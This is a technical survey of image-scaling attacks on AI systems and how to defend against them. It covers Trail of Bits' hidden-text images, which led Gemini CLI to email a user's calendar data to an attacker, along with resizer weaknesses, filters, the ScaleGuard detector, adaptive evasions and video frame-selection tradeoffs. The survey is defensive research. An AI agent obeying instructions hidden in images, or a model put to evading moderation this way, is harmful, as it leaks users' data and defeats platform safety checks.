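Even a scorer that nobody has tampered with can receive the wrong picture, because software resizes images before any model processes them. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated images that looked harmless at full size but showed written instructions when AI products shrank them. In the main example from its *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, a user uploaded such an image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool for its Gemini models. The model followed the hidden instructions and emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The tool showed no preview of the shrunken image, so the user could not see the text.

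The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Google's developer platform Vertex AI, and Genspark, another company's AI product. Vertex AI Studio displays the uploaded image at full size, so the user sees a different picture from the one the model receives.

Stealing the calendar data required a second weakness. Trail of Bits had connected Gemini CLI to Zapier, a service that links apps, using Zapier's default configuration, which approves every action without asking the user. Google reportedly replied that this was not a vulnerability in its own default configuration, because users have to override safety settings before the attack can succeed. AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned* reports this reply second-hand and may leave out parts of it. If the summary is accurate, Google's reply addresses the theft but not the hidden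 text, which the model would still receive with safer settings.

### Avoiding the resize or limiting the damage

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. Without a limit, large images would take a lot of computation. An image of 4,368 × 4,368 pixels, split into 16-pixel patches, produces 74,529 tokens, compared with 196 at 224 × 224. With a limit, users have to shrink large images themselves, but they can look at the result before uploading it. A limit is less practical for video moderation, because a platform can hardly reject every high-definition video.

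If a system has to shrink images, Trail of Bits recommends showing users exactly what the model receives. That helps someone who uploads a single photo, but not an automated moderator or an AI agent that collects images from web pages by itself.

According to Trail of Bits, the strongest measure is to require the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action, such as sending an email. A later Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), added the "action selector" pattern, in which the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions. The talk also warned about other preprocessing steps, including audio conversion and dithering, which reduces the number of colours in an image.

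These measures limit what hidden text can make a system do, but the model still receives the wrong picture. Moderation systems therefore need a safer way to resize images, because an attacker can succeed by getting a wrong verdict, without making the model take any action.

### Why shrinking can change a picture

When software shrinks an image to a quarter of its width and height, each block of 4 × 4 pixels becomes a single pixel. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour sampling, copies one of the 16 pixels and ignores the rest. If an attacker makes the copied pixel 200 levels brighter on the 0-to-255 scale, the output pixel brightens by the same amount, but the average brightness of the original block rises by only 200 / 16 = 12.5 levels. Doing this across the whole image gives the model an entirely different picture, while a person looking at the full-size image sees little more than faint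 speckles.

If the resizer averages the block instead, the attacker has to raise the average by 200. They could brighten all 16 pixels by 200, or brighten fewer pixels by more. Since no pixel can go above 255, they would have to change at least 13 of the 16. Anyone looking at the full-size image would notice the change.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, identified this uneven use of pixels as the root cause of image-scaling attacks. The share of pixels that a resizer reads is at most

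r = (σₕ × σᵥ) / (βₕ × βᵥ)

where β is the factor by which the image shrinks and σ is the width in pixels of the window that the resizer reads for each output pixel, both measured horizontally and vertically. An attacker can't usually change σ but can increase β by uploading a larger image. The researchers looked up the window widths in three widely used imaging libraries. These are the resulting upper limits when an image shrinks tenfold in each direction:

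| Method | OpenCV | TensorFlow | Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Bilinear | 4% | 4% | 100% |
| Bicubic | 16% | 16% | 100% |
| Lanczos | 64% | – | 100% |
| Area | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Pillow widens its window as the reduction grows, except in nearest-neighbour sampling, while OpenCV and TensorFlow mostly keep theirs fixed. Two systems can therefore both use "bilinear" resizing, the usual default, and differ greatly in how exposed they are. The real share can also be lower than the table suggests, because at certain whole-number reductions the bilinear and bicubic methods in OpenCV and TensorFlow read only one pixel for each output pixel, as nearest-neighbour sampling does. The libraries may have changed since 2020, so a platform should check the versions it runs.

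When a bilinear resizer with a fixed window shrinks a 1920 × 1080 video frame to 224 × 224, it reads at most about 10% of the pixels. In principle, an uploader could use the rest to show viewers a fight while the model receives a picture of a beach. Compressing the video again on upload would probably disturb such carefully placed pixels, but this is a guess because these studies tested still images.

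### Resizers that read every pixel

The most direct remedy is a resizer that reads every pixel. Area scaling averages each block, as in the example, and gives every pixel equal weight. Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods also read every pixel but give more weight to those near the centre of the window.

Quiring and colleagues tested these resizers on 600 photos from ImageNet, pairing each with a random picture of something else for the attacker to hide in it. The photos were between two and ten times larger than the input of the classifier, VGG19. An attack succeeded only if the classifier recognised the hidden picture after the image was shrunk and people looking at the full-size image missed it. The researchers checked the second condition with 36 volunteers.

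The hidden picture almost always fooled the classifier, whichever library shrank the image. The lowest success rate was 87%, for Pillow's bilinear method. But whether people noticed the hidden picture depended greatly on the library. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, the volunteers missed most of the hidden pictures when the image was shrunk more than fivefold. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, they always noticed, because the attacker had to alter so much of the image.

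The researchers then tested adaptive attacks. Against Pillow, they concentrated the changes in a few pixels. Only one of 240 attempts fooled the classifier, and it left obvious traces in the full-size image.

The standard attack doesn't work on area scaling, so the researchers designed two new ones. The first spread small changes over each whole block of pixels, and the second changed as few pixels as possible. Both controlled the shrunken image every time but ruined the original. The second still had to alter about half the pixels in most images, and 28% in the easiest. When the researchers let the attacker choose the photo that most resembled the hidden picture, the damage was smaller but still plainly visible.

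This is good evidence that area scaling stops an attacker from hiding one complete picture inside another. Area scaling is less effective at restoring the original, because the attacker's pixels still contribute to the average. Quiring and colleagues found that the classifier no longer gave the attacker's label but didn't always give the right one. A wrong label may be enough for an uploader who only wants a moderator to overlook a fight. Averaging also takes longer than copying single pixels and can blur fine detail. Quiring and colleagues don't report how area scaling affects accuracy on clean images.

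### Rebuilding the pixels that the resizer will read

Quiring and colleagues proposed filters that run before an existing resizer to recover the original picture. A defender who knows the resizer can work out which pixels it will read. The filters replace each of these pixels with a value from the surrounding ones. They ignore any surrounding pixels that the resizer will also read, because the attacker has probably altered those too.

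The median filter uses the middle value of the surrounding pixels. In the fourfold example, the window is 8 × 8 pixels, and about 60 of those pixels remain after the exclusions. Attackers would have to change about 30 pixels to set the median to any value they like, where one was enough before. The random filter picks one of the surrounding pixels, which is faster but produces a noisier picture.

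Both filters stopped all of the standard attacks. With the median filter, the classifier gave the original photo's label for at least 99.6% of attacked images, and its predictions stayed correct for about 99% of clean ones. With the random filter, these figures ranged from 88% to 98% depending on the resizer. Both filters ran almost ten times faster than the classifier, so they would add little to the running time.

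*Decamouflage*, a competing proposal from the same year, argues that these filters are incompatible with existing resizers and degrade the image. The accuracy figures suggest that the median filter does little damage, at least when the task is to name the main object in a photo. It probably does more when the task is to read text. When the filter runs before nearest-neighbour sampling, every pixel the model receives is a median, and a median can erase a line only a pixel or two wide. A system that reads scanned documents or number plates would need to be tested separately.

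Quiring and colleagues also attacked the filters with full knowledge of how they worked. The median filter blocked the attacks until the attacker could change about 40% of the pixels in each window, and the random filter withstood even larger changes. Changing 20% already left clear traces, and the volunteers spotted nearly all the attacks on the median filter. The researchers concluded that both filters were robust. In their university's announcement of the work (TU Braunschweig, 2020), co-author Konrad Rieck said that nobody had yet reported a real attack of this kind.

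### Getting small changes through the median filter

These tests covered only attackers who wanted to hide a complete picture. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (published at ICML in 2022), Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) considered an attacker who hides only a faint alteration, just strong enough to make the classifier mislabel the image. The median filter is much less effective against this attack.

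For small alterations, the median gives an attacker more influence than plain averaging would. Suppose nine pixels have the brightness values 96 through 104, so their median is 100. Raising the median to 200 means setting the five brightest pixels to 200, a total change of 490 levels. Raising it to 103 means setting only three pixels (those at 100, 101 and 102) to 103, a total change of 6 levels, whereas raising the average by 3 would take a total change of 27.

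Gao and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photos of 672 × 672 pixels that the system shrank to 224 × 224. The attacker could submit images and learn the resulting label, but knew nothing else about the classifier. They compared attacks on the classifier alone with attacks on the whole system, including the resizer. These are the success rates of two established attack methods after 20,000 queries, with the same limit on the total alteration, adjusted for image size:

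| What the attacker targets | HSJ | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 53% | 52% |
| Whole system, no filter | 90% | 86% |
| Whole system with median filter, attack not adapted | 34% | 34% |
| Whole system with median filter, attack adapted | 67% | 59% |

An unprotected resizer made the attacks far more successful. Adding the median filter brought success below the rate for the classifier alone, but mostly because the filter disrupted the attack's search for useful changes. After the researchers adapted the search, the attacks again succeeded more often than they did against the classifier alone.

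The median filter was still worth having. Exploiting the resizer gained the HSJ attack 37 points without the filter and 14 with it, and gained Sign-OPT 35 and 8. The filter thus removed more than half of the gain, even against an attacker who had adapted, although Gao and colleagues are right that it leaves part of the weakness in place.

Gao and colleagues couldn't get around the random filter, even when they gave the attacker full access to the classifier. They attribute this to the filter giving every pixel the same weight when averaged over its random choices. Area scaling gives pixels equal weight on every run, without the noise that reduced accuracy in Quiring and colleagues' tests, which is a good argument for choosing it over either filter. Gao and colleagues also recommend resizers that are robust by design, but acknowledge that changing the resizer can mean replacing software libraries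 or even retraining the model.

Exploiting resizing also made an attack more successful on a commercial image-analysis service from the Chinese company Tencent. At the larger alteration limit used in this test, the attack succeeded on 52% of images, compared with 22% for the same method when it didn't exploit resizing. The 3,000 queries per image cost about $1.18.

Gao and colleagues also got past three detectors from *Decamouflage* (2020), because alterations this faint didn't produce the distortions that the detectors measure. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) later introduced detectors that reliably caught attacks replacing the whole shrunken image, even when the attacker knew about the detectors. It also reports strong results against attacks that change only a small part of the image. Gao and colleagues' attack differs from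 both kinds because it spreads a faint alteration over the whole image.

### Coarse patterns that survive averaging

Averaging removes an alteration only if the alteration varies within each block. Research on protecting photos from AI editing shows this, because photo owners want their alterations to survive resizing. In *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), owners add faint changes that make AI editing tools fail, but they don't know how far those tools will shrink the photo.

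If the alteration is fine-grained and evenly spread, shrinking the image by a factor of s in each direction leaves only 1/s² of its energy. In one test, halving the image's width and height cut the alteration's effect on the edited photo by about half, and shrinking it threefold cut the effect by 72%. But an alteration with the same value across each block passes through averaging unchanged. Write δ for the alteration and R for a resizer that takes a weighted average, with no negative weights. Then

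max |R(δ)| ≤ max |δ|

so the resizer can't make the alteration stronger, but it doesn't have to make it weaker either. An alteration of 8 levels that is constant over each 4 × 4 block is still 8 levels after a fourfold reduction by area scaling. Guo and colleagues used this to design alterations that work over a whole range of reductions. At the least favourable size, these disrupted two recent editing models 2.3 to 2.4 times as much as the best earlier method.

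Downscaling to 360p worked well against PoisonVID's fine pattern, but an attacker who expected the downscaling could use a coarser one. A coarser pattern may be less effective at lowering the relevance score, so it is unknown how much of the attack's success would return. A platform still shouldn't assume the improvement would last.

Readable text can also survive averaging. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in the light and dark areas of textured scenes such as foliage and woven fabric. Models typically couldn't read the text at 512 × 512 pixels but often could after Lanczos resampling shrank the image to 64 × 64. Lanczos reads every pixel at that reduction, so skipped pixels can't explain the result. The text was in the picture's coarse structure, and shrinking removed the texture that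 disguised it. The effect was much weaker when the images shrank less, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim that people would miss the text at full size. Generic image filters gave little protection, so the researchers propose comparing what the model reads at several sizes.

Trail of Bits advises against relying on the least vulnerable resizing method, while Quiring and colleagues recommend area scaling. These positions are compatible. Area scaling prevents a serious attack in which someone replaces the picture by altering a few well-placed pixels, so there is little reason to keep using a resizer that skips most of the image. But area scaling doesn't ensure that the content that remains after averaging is safe.

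### Attacks that adjust to the model's answers

*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, posted December 2025) describes an attack that repeatedly adjusts an image based on the target model's answers. Zeeshan and Satti tested it only on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The abstract reports a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for attacks that don't adjust the image. The results section reports 87% and 91% for two versions of the attack, each tested in 100 trials on a set of 20 images, and gives no results for the non-adjusting attacks.

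It is unclear how much of this success depends on resizing. The success rate was between 86% and 92% with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing. Zeeshan and Satti take this as a sign that the attack works on many systems, but the rates would also be similar if the alterations confused the model directly and resizing made no difference. The paper has no test without resizing to rule this out. It also reports identical figures for successful attacks and for unintended answers of any kind, so it doesn't show how often Gemini obeyed a hidden instruction.

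The claim that people can't see the alterations is also doubtful. The average distance between the original and altered images corresponds to a typical change of 18 to 22 brightness levels per pixel, more than twice the maximum that PoisonVID allows. The researchers didn't ask anyone to look at the images.

Zeeshan and Satti suggest three defences, none of which they tested: checking whether the model's answers agree across image sizes, training models on altered images that have been resized, and designing models that depend less on image size. They expect simple visual inspection to fail, but this follows only if the alterations are hard to see.

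Because the attack uses the model's answers to adjust the image, a platform could also look for many near-identical uploads from the same user. An ordinary rate limit might not be enough, since the paper reports only 12 to 16 queries per image. That figure is puzzling because the paper also reports an average of 23 to 32 rounds of adjustment, and each round should need at least one answer from the model. Repeating the experiment with area scaling, and again with images that need no resizing, would show whether a safer resizer helps against this attack.

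## Comparing what a model reads at different image sizes

Safer resizing doesn't remove coarse hidden text, but a defender can have a model read the image at several sizes and reject it if the small copies contain text that the large one doesn't. Zhao and colleagues built a check like this, ScaleGuard, and tested it on their own images with hidden instructions. It stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. It rejected no harmless images, but the test included only 70.

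### Text that appears only in the small copy

Zhao and colleagues call the effect scale-induced semantic shift, meaning that a model gets a different message from the same picture at different sizes. They made 300 test images by combining 30 short commands, such as "CLICK DELETE", with ten textured scenes. Four commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini-3-Flash) described each image at 512 × 512 pixels and again after shrinking. An attack succeeded only if the command was missing from the first description and present in the second. These are the averages over the four models:

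| Width and height after shrinking | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 pixels | 17.68% |
| 224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 336 pixels | 5.60% |

The models differed most at 128 pixels, where the attack succeeded on 31% of images with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 7% with Gemini-3-Flash.

A system can therefore avoid most of the problem by not shrinking images this far, as some services already do. Vohra and Xu (2026) report in *Know When to Zoom* that newer Claude models receive images at full size unless the long side exceeds 2,576 pixels or the image needs more than 4,784 tokens. Such a model would receive a 512-pixel image at full size unless other software had shrunk it first.

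What happens to larger originals is less clear. If the effect depends on how many times smaller the image becomes, an attacker could start with a 4,000-pixel image and have the text appear at 500. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) gives some evidence that the final size matters more. The study tested 11 models on 112 generated images, half with hidden words and half with hidden objects such as faces or animals. At full size, which ranged from 512 to 1,440 pixels, the models recognised at most 5.4% of either kind when asked directly. When the images were shrunk to between 32 and 128 pixels, the models recognised 91% to 100%. But the study compared different size ranges on only one image, so the question is still open.

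Their results also suggest a different risk for moderation. People can often recognise the hidden content by squinting or stepping back, so an uploader could show viewers content that a model misses at full size. Checking the small copy as well would help the moderator find it. ScaleGuard compares only text, so it would help with hidden words but not hidden objects.

An agent that reads a hidden command doesn't necessarily obey it. Zhao and colleagues placed their images on a web page with buttons and had two AI agents use the page. Gemini-3-Flash reported the hidden text in 68% of episodes and GPT-4o in 30%, compared with 37% and 13% for a baseline. The agents took an action that served the attacker in only 4.0% and 3.7% of episodes, compared with 2.3% and 1.7% for the baseline. With 300 episodes each, that is 12 and 11 cases compared with 7 and 5, and the difference for either agent alone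 could be chance.

The task also told the agents to look for hidden text, which most real users wouldn't do. The page displayed the images at 512 pixels, so an agent searching for the text might have found it unless the agent's software had shrunk the screenshot.

### How ScaleGuard decides

ScaleGuard runs before the model that answers the user:

1. It makes ten views of the image. One is 512 pixels wide. The other nine are 256, 128 and 64 pixels wide, with three versions of each size made by area, bicubic and Lanczos resizing.
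2. A model reads the text in every view.
3. ScaleGuard compares the transcripts and looks for text that is missing from the large view but appears consistently in the small ones.
4. If enough of the small views agree, it rejects the image. Otherwise the image goes through unchanged.

The decision depends on two thresholds, one for how similar the transcripts are and one for how many small views must vote for rejection. Zhao and colleagues set both using 30 attacked images and 30 clean ones, and allowed at most 5% of the clean images to be rejected, which here means no more than one. They then kept the thresholds fixed and tested ScaleGuard on images made from other prompts.

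### How many attacks it stopped

These tests targeted Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, and used a more lenient judge to decide which attacks had worked, so the results aren't comparable with those for the four commercial models.

Of 70 attacked images, 43 fooled the undefended model. ScaleGuard rejected 28 images, including 26 of those 43, which lowered the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. With so few images, the 95% confidence interval for the 24.3% rate runs from 14% to 34%.

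Zhao and colleagues also tried five general-purpose transformations on 100 attacked images: area resizing, a median filter, JPEG compression followed by area resizing, a slight blur, and random masking with a majority vote over five copies. The attack succeeded on 68% of images without a defence and on 67% to 69% with any one of the five. The transformations probably failed because the letters are large. A stroke one pixel wide in the 64-pixel copy is about eight pixels wide in the original, so a 3 × 3 median filter can't erase it.

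For the adaptive attack, the researchers gave the attacker access to ScaleGuard with its thresholds fixed. They found eight images that had evaded it, retrained the image generator on them once, and made 40 new attacked images from prompts that the retraining hadn't used. The attack succeeded on 17 of the 40 without ScaleGuard (42.5%) and on 6 with it (15.0%).

This was a weak adaptive attack. ScaleGuard stopped 65% of the attacks that would have worked, slightly more than the 60% it stopped when the attacker didn't know about it. The retraining seems to have made the attack less effective instead of stealthier. An attacker who knew about ScaleGuard would have done better using the original images. VideoPure's results showed the same warning sign. The 15.0% is therefore weak evidence of how ScaleGuard would perform against someone who spent weeks trying to beat it.

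The success rates also depend on the judge, and the main judge counted partial recovery of the command as a success. Under a stricter judge that required an exact match, the original attack's success rate was only 15.7% without ScaleGuard and 5.7% with it. The adaptive attack's rate fell from 17.5% to 7.5%, but this was a drop from seven images to three and could be chance.

### Clean images and small print

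ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 clean images in the first test and none of the 40 in the second. To see what this allows, let p be the true rate of false rejections. The chance of seeing none in 70 images is (1 − p)^70, which falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/70) ≈ 4.2%

At 95% confidence, the results for the 70 images are compatible with any false rejection rate up to about 4.2%, so a platform that checked a million clean images a day could still be rejecting about 42,000 of them. For the 40 images, the limit is about 7.2%. Combining the two groups would overstate the evidence, because the prompts used for the 40 were also used for the 70.

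Benign images often contain small print that becomes unreadable when they are shrunk. Vohra and Xu printed random codes on plain images and found the smallest letters that models read correctly half the time. For all seven models they tested, the limit was 6 pixels or less on a 1,024-pixel image, and mostly between 4 and 5. If the same limit holds for tiny images, letters in a 512-pixel image have to be at least 32 to 48 pixels tall for a model to read them when the image is shrunk to 64 pixels. Most text in a photographed receipt is much smaller.

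A detector that rejected every disagreement between sizes would therefore reject most documents. ScaleGuard avoids this by counting only text that appears as the image shrinks, not text that vanishes. It could still wrongly reject a document if a model invented words for letters it could no longer make out. This seems fairly rare when the task is to copy text. When the codes were far too small to read, no model claimed to have read them more than 14% of the time. The vote makes this error less likely, since the model would have to invent similar text for several blurred views.

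Comparing answers to questions would be riskier. When Vohra and Xu asked multiple-choice questions about details lost from large photos, two Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43% and 48% of cases. A moderator who compared answers to "Does this image contain violence?" across image sizes might find many disagreements that were not caused by an attack.

Some harmless images contain text that is easier to read when the image is small, such as a slogan spelled out in a flower bed or a word made from hundreds of tiny photos. ScaleGuard would probably reject these. The clean images in the test matched the attacked ones, so they probably included few such images and few ordinary documents. A better test would use thousands of real uploads, including signs, receipts, posters and screenshots.

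### Older detectors that compare pixels

Detectors for image-scaling attacks also compare copies of an image, but they compare pixels instead of text. They shrink the image to the model's input size, enlarge it again, and measure how much the result differs from the original. An ordinary photo only becomes blurrier, but if an attacker has hidden a different picture in the image, the enlarged copy shows that picture.

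*Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) describes an early version that compares histograms, which count how many pixels have each brightness. A histogram ignores where the pixels are, and an adaptive attack exploited this. *Decamouflage* compares the two images pixel by pixel instead. One of its measures is the mean squared error,

MSE = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

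where xᵢ and yᵢ are the brightness of the same pixel in the original and the enlarged copy, and n is the number of pixels. The detector flags an image if the error exceeds about 1,715, a typical difference of 41 brightness levels. Clean images averaged 219, or about 15 levels.

The researchers chose this threshold using 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images, then tested it on the same numbers from another dataset. They also tried setting a threshold from clean images alone, for a defender who has no examples of attacks. Quiring and colleagues later repeated the comparison on ImageNet photos, with attacks that replaced the whole shrunken picture and attacks that added only a small square to it. The table sets these results beside ScaleGuard's, with some of the detection rates calculated from the published accuracy:

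| Comparison and test | Attacks detected | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, original test, threshold set with attacks | 100% | 0.1% |
| Pixels, original test, threshold set without attacks | 100% | 1.0% |
| Pixels, later test, whole picture replaced | 98% | 0.5% |
| Pixels, later test, small square added | under 1% | 0.8% |
| Text (ScaleGuard), attacker unaware | 40% | 0 of 70 |
| Text (ScaleGuard), one round of adaptation | 27.5% | 0 of 40 |

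The fourth row shows the main weakness of comparing whole images. A small square barely changes the average error, so the detector missed almost every attack.

*Decamouflage* combines this comparison with two other checks by majority vote. One of them counts bright points in the image's frequency spectrum, which describes the picture as a sum of regular waves. In the later test, that check did no better than guessing, partly because ordinary patterns such as a car's radiator grille can also produce several bright points. Quiring and colleagues did much better by calculating where a scaling attack must leave traces in the spectrum. Their best version detected every attack on the whole picture without a false alarm, and another version was about 90% accurate on the small squares. But when the attacker disguised the traces, the best version's accuracy on whole pictures fell from 100% to 62%,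 while 99% of the attacks still worked.

They expect the pixel comparison to hold up better against an informed attacker because, whatever the attacker does, the shrunken image has to contain the hidden picture, and enlarging that image preserves the picture. They checked that the enlarging code in three imaging libraries does preserve it, but didn't try to build an attack.

None of this is likely to help against Zhao and colleagues' images. Their hidden text survives shrinking, so the enlarged copy should look like a blurred version of the original, as it does for a clean image. Nobody seems to have tested this. ScaleGuard is also likely to miss some scaling attacks, because each attack works for a particular resizer and output size, and ScaleGuard's nine small views may not include that combination. A platform could add a view made with its own resizer, so that ScaleGuard at least reads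 what the model will receive.

### Ten readings for every image

The pixel comparison took 11 milliseconds per image on an ordinary PC. ScaleGuard needs a vision-language model to read ten views, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how long that takes.

The number of tokens needed to read all ten views depends on how a service counts image tokens. Under the rule that Vohra and Xu give for Claude, one token covers 28 × 28 pixels, so the small views add few tokens. All ten would take about 760 tokens, roughly twice the 361 for the 512-pixel view alone. Gemini's default setting uses about 1,100 tokens for an image of any size, so ten views would take about 11,000. For a video with 32 selected frames, ScaleGuard would need 320 readings.

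A platform could probably avoid most of this work by reading one 64-pixel view first and making the other views only if that one contains text. Most photos have no letters large enough to remain readable at that size. This shortcut would miss text that appears only at 128 or 256 pixels, but the attack was much less successful at larger sizes.

More views wouldn't help against an instruction that a model can read at every size. ScaleGuard lets such an image through because the transcripts match, and the researchers' measure doesn't count it as a successful attack because the text is already readable at 512 pixels. An AI agent may also obey a plainly visible command, so it still needs the user's confirmation before taking a sensitive action.

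## What safer frame selection costs in accuracy and computation

PoisonVID works by lowering relevance scores, so a platform could try to protect itself by relying on them less. But prompt-guided sampling uses those scores to help a model answer questions from a limited number of frames, so ignoring them reduces accuracy. For Adaptive Keyframe Sampling (AKS), tests by three research groups suggest a loss of about 1 to 5 percentage points on standard benchmarks with 32 frames. The loss is larger for some newer samplers. Some models can make up for it by using more frames, which can take less time than scoring.

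### How AKS balances relevance with coverage

Tang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Keyframe Sampling for Long Video Understanding*, start from two ways in which a sampler can fail. If it keeps only the highest-scoring frames, they may all come from one short stretch of the video. If it spreads its frames evenly, it may miss the moment that the question is about. AKS therefore looks for the set S of N frames that maximises

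Σ r(f, q) + λ × c(S)

where the sum adds up the relevance scores of the frames in S, c(S) is higher when those frames cover the timeline more evenly, and λ sets the balance.

Finding the best set of frames exactly would take too long, so AKS approximates it. It compares the average of the N highest scores with the average of all the scores. If the gap exceeds a threshold, AKS keeps the N highest-scoring frames. Otherwise it cuts the video in half and repeats the test on each half, selecting N/2 frames from each, down to a maximum depth.

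Suppose that in the two-minute interview with four seconds of fighting, the fight's four candidate frames score 0.9, the other 116 score 0.02, and the threshold is 0.2. Over the whole video, the top 32 frames average 0.13 and all the candidates average 0.05. The gap of 0.08 is below the threshold, so AKS splits the video in half. In the half with the fight, the gap is 0.16, so AKS splits again. In the quarter with the fight, the gap is 0.32, which is above the threshold, so AKS keeps the top eight frames, including all four of the fight.

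If PoisonVID lowers the fight's scores to 0.0002, no gap appears and AKS keeps splitting the timeline. This spreads out the selected frames, but AKS still picks the highest scorers within each part, so it selects the interview frames around the fight instead. Spreading frames this way therefore gives little protection against lowered scores, which probably explains why AKS kept fewer of the altered frames than uniform sampling did in Cao and colleagues' tests.

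Tang and colleagues compared AKS with simpler rules on two sets of multiple-choice questions, LongVideoBench and Video-MME, whose videos last up to about an hour. The model was LLaVA-Video-7B with 64 frames, and the figures are accuracy in percent:

| Selection rule | LongVideoBench | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 58.9 | 64.4 |
| Highest scores only | 62.4 | 63.7 |
| Highest scores within equal parts of the video | 60.2 | 65.2 |
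| AKS | 62.7 | 65.3 |

Many LongVideoBench questions concern a single moment, so relevance matters more there. Video-MME questions often depend on several moments, and picking frames by score alone did worse than uniform sampling.

The AKS row slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because its two figures come from different settings of threshold and depth. The best setting for LongVideoBench scored 64.0% on Video-MME, below uniform sampling. A platform has to pick one setting for all questions, and a reasonable compromise scored 62.2% on LongVideoBench and 65.0% on Video-MME.

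### How the gain changes with the frame budget

Several other groups have tested AKS against uniform sampling. Li, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *KFS-Bench*, did so while building a benchmark for samplers. Zhang, Nautiyal and colleagues (2026), in *ProbFaS*, compared 14 published selectors with their own, and added a third benchmark, MLVU. The table gives the gain of AKS over uniform sampling in percentage points, with the same model and number of frames on both sides:

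| Model and source | Benchmark | 16 frames | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B, Tang and colleagues | LongVideoBench | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | – |
| | Video-MME | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Li and colleagues | LongVideoBench | – | 4.3 | 3.7 | – |
| | Video-MME | – | 1.9 | 0.5 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang and colleagues | LongVideoBench | – | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| | Video-MME | – | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
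| | MLVU | – | 4.4 | 4.1 | 0.9 |

The gain generally shrinks as the number of frames increases, and little of it remains at 128 frames. The LongVideoBench set used here has 1,337 questions, so a gain of one percentage point means only about 13 more correct answers.

The measured gain also varies between studies. Zhang and colleagues also tested AKS's selections with LLaVA-Video-7B, and at 32 frames they measured a gain of 1.3 points on LongVideoBench, compared with 4.0 in Tang and colleagues' own test. On Video-MME, Zhang and colleagues measured the larger gain, 1.9 points compared with 0.7. They ran the released code with its default settings, which may explain part of the difference.

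Hu, Gao and colleagues saw the same decline with a trained selector in *M-LLM Based Video Frame Selection for Efficient Video Understanding*. On the NExT-QA benchmark, the selector's gain over uniform sampling fell from 2.1 points with 4 frames to 0.3 with 32. In a separate test, choosing frames by plain CLIP scores did about as well as uniform sampling, scoring 0.2 points higher on one benchmark and 0.2 lower on another.

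But the gain doesn't always disappear. *MarKey* (2026) reports improvements for two Qwen models of 3.8 and 4.2 points over uniform sampling at 128 frames. Zhang and colleagues' own selector, ProbFaS, still gained 5.3 points on MLVU with the same number of frames.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest why relevance scores help so little in many samplers. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B one frame at a time and measured the probability it assigned to the correct answer. Frame rankings based on CLIP, BLIP-2 or SigLIP scores barely matched the rankings by this measure, with a median correlation of 0.06 to 0.08 and a negative correlation on over 40% of questions. A platform that stops trusting such a score gives up a fairly weak signal, at least for general questions.

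### Going back to uniform or random sampling

A platform that returns fully to uniform sampling gives up the accuracy it gained from frame selection. For AKS with 32 frames, that gain is between 0.7 and 5.0 points in tests by Tang and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues. *Reason First, Retrieve What Matters* (2026) reports a gain of only 0.2 points for AKS on Video-MME with Qwen3-VL. For ProbFaS, the gain is 3.5 points on Video-MME, 8.8 on LongVideoBench and 13.5 on MLVU.

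These averages probably understate the loss for a moderator. Zhang and colleagues found that their selector helped most with questions about one or a few moments, and "Does this video contain violence?" is usually that kind of question. FRAG had also mostly prevented plain four-second replacement, but that attack would work again without relevance scores.

Few papers on frame selection report a random baseline, so the accuracy lost by random sampling mostly has to be estimated. The loss is probably close to that of uniform sampling, since jittering the sampling times barely changed accuracy in the one VideoLLM test described earlier. *QCA* (2026) partly tests random selection, using a sampler that picks an anchor frame in each segment of the video and chooses others from the rest of the segment. On Video-MME, accuracy was 67.6% with uniform selection and 70.4% with a version of the sampler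 that used only the question-matching score. Random anchors lost most of that gain, with an accuracy of 68.2%.

A platform can also choose frames by content without using the question. Li and colleagues grouped similar frames with K-means, a standard clustering method, and sampled from every group. This scored up to 2.6 points higher than uniform sampling, and on Video-MME with 64 frames it beat AKS with two of the three models. The method has no relevance score for an attacker to lower, but an attacker might be able to disturb the grouping.

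### Paying with more frames

With Qwen3-VL-8B, uniformly sampling more frames can replace AKS. Uniform sampling with 64 frames matched AKS with 32 frames on MLVU (both scored 68.1%) and beat it by 1.4 points on Video-MME and 1.7 points on LongVideoBench.

Using more uniformly sampled frames didn't make up for the lack of a selector with LLaVA-Video-7B on LongVideoBench, where the model scored 58.9% with 64 uniform frames and 61.9% with 32 frames chosen by AKS. Better selectors are even harder to replace this way. *FORTE* (2026) reports that 16 of its selected frames matched 64 uniform ones on average. ProbFaS scored 69.2% on LongVideoBench with 32 frames, while uniform sampling with up to 768 frames reached 66.6%.

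Sampling more frames uniformly doesn't raise the share of harmful ones, so a platform could recover its benchmark accuracy this way and still miss a fight in the video.

### Reserving some frames for random instants

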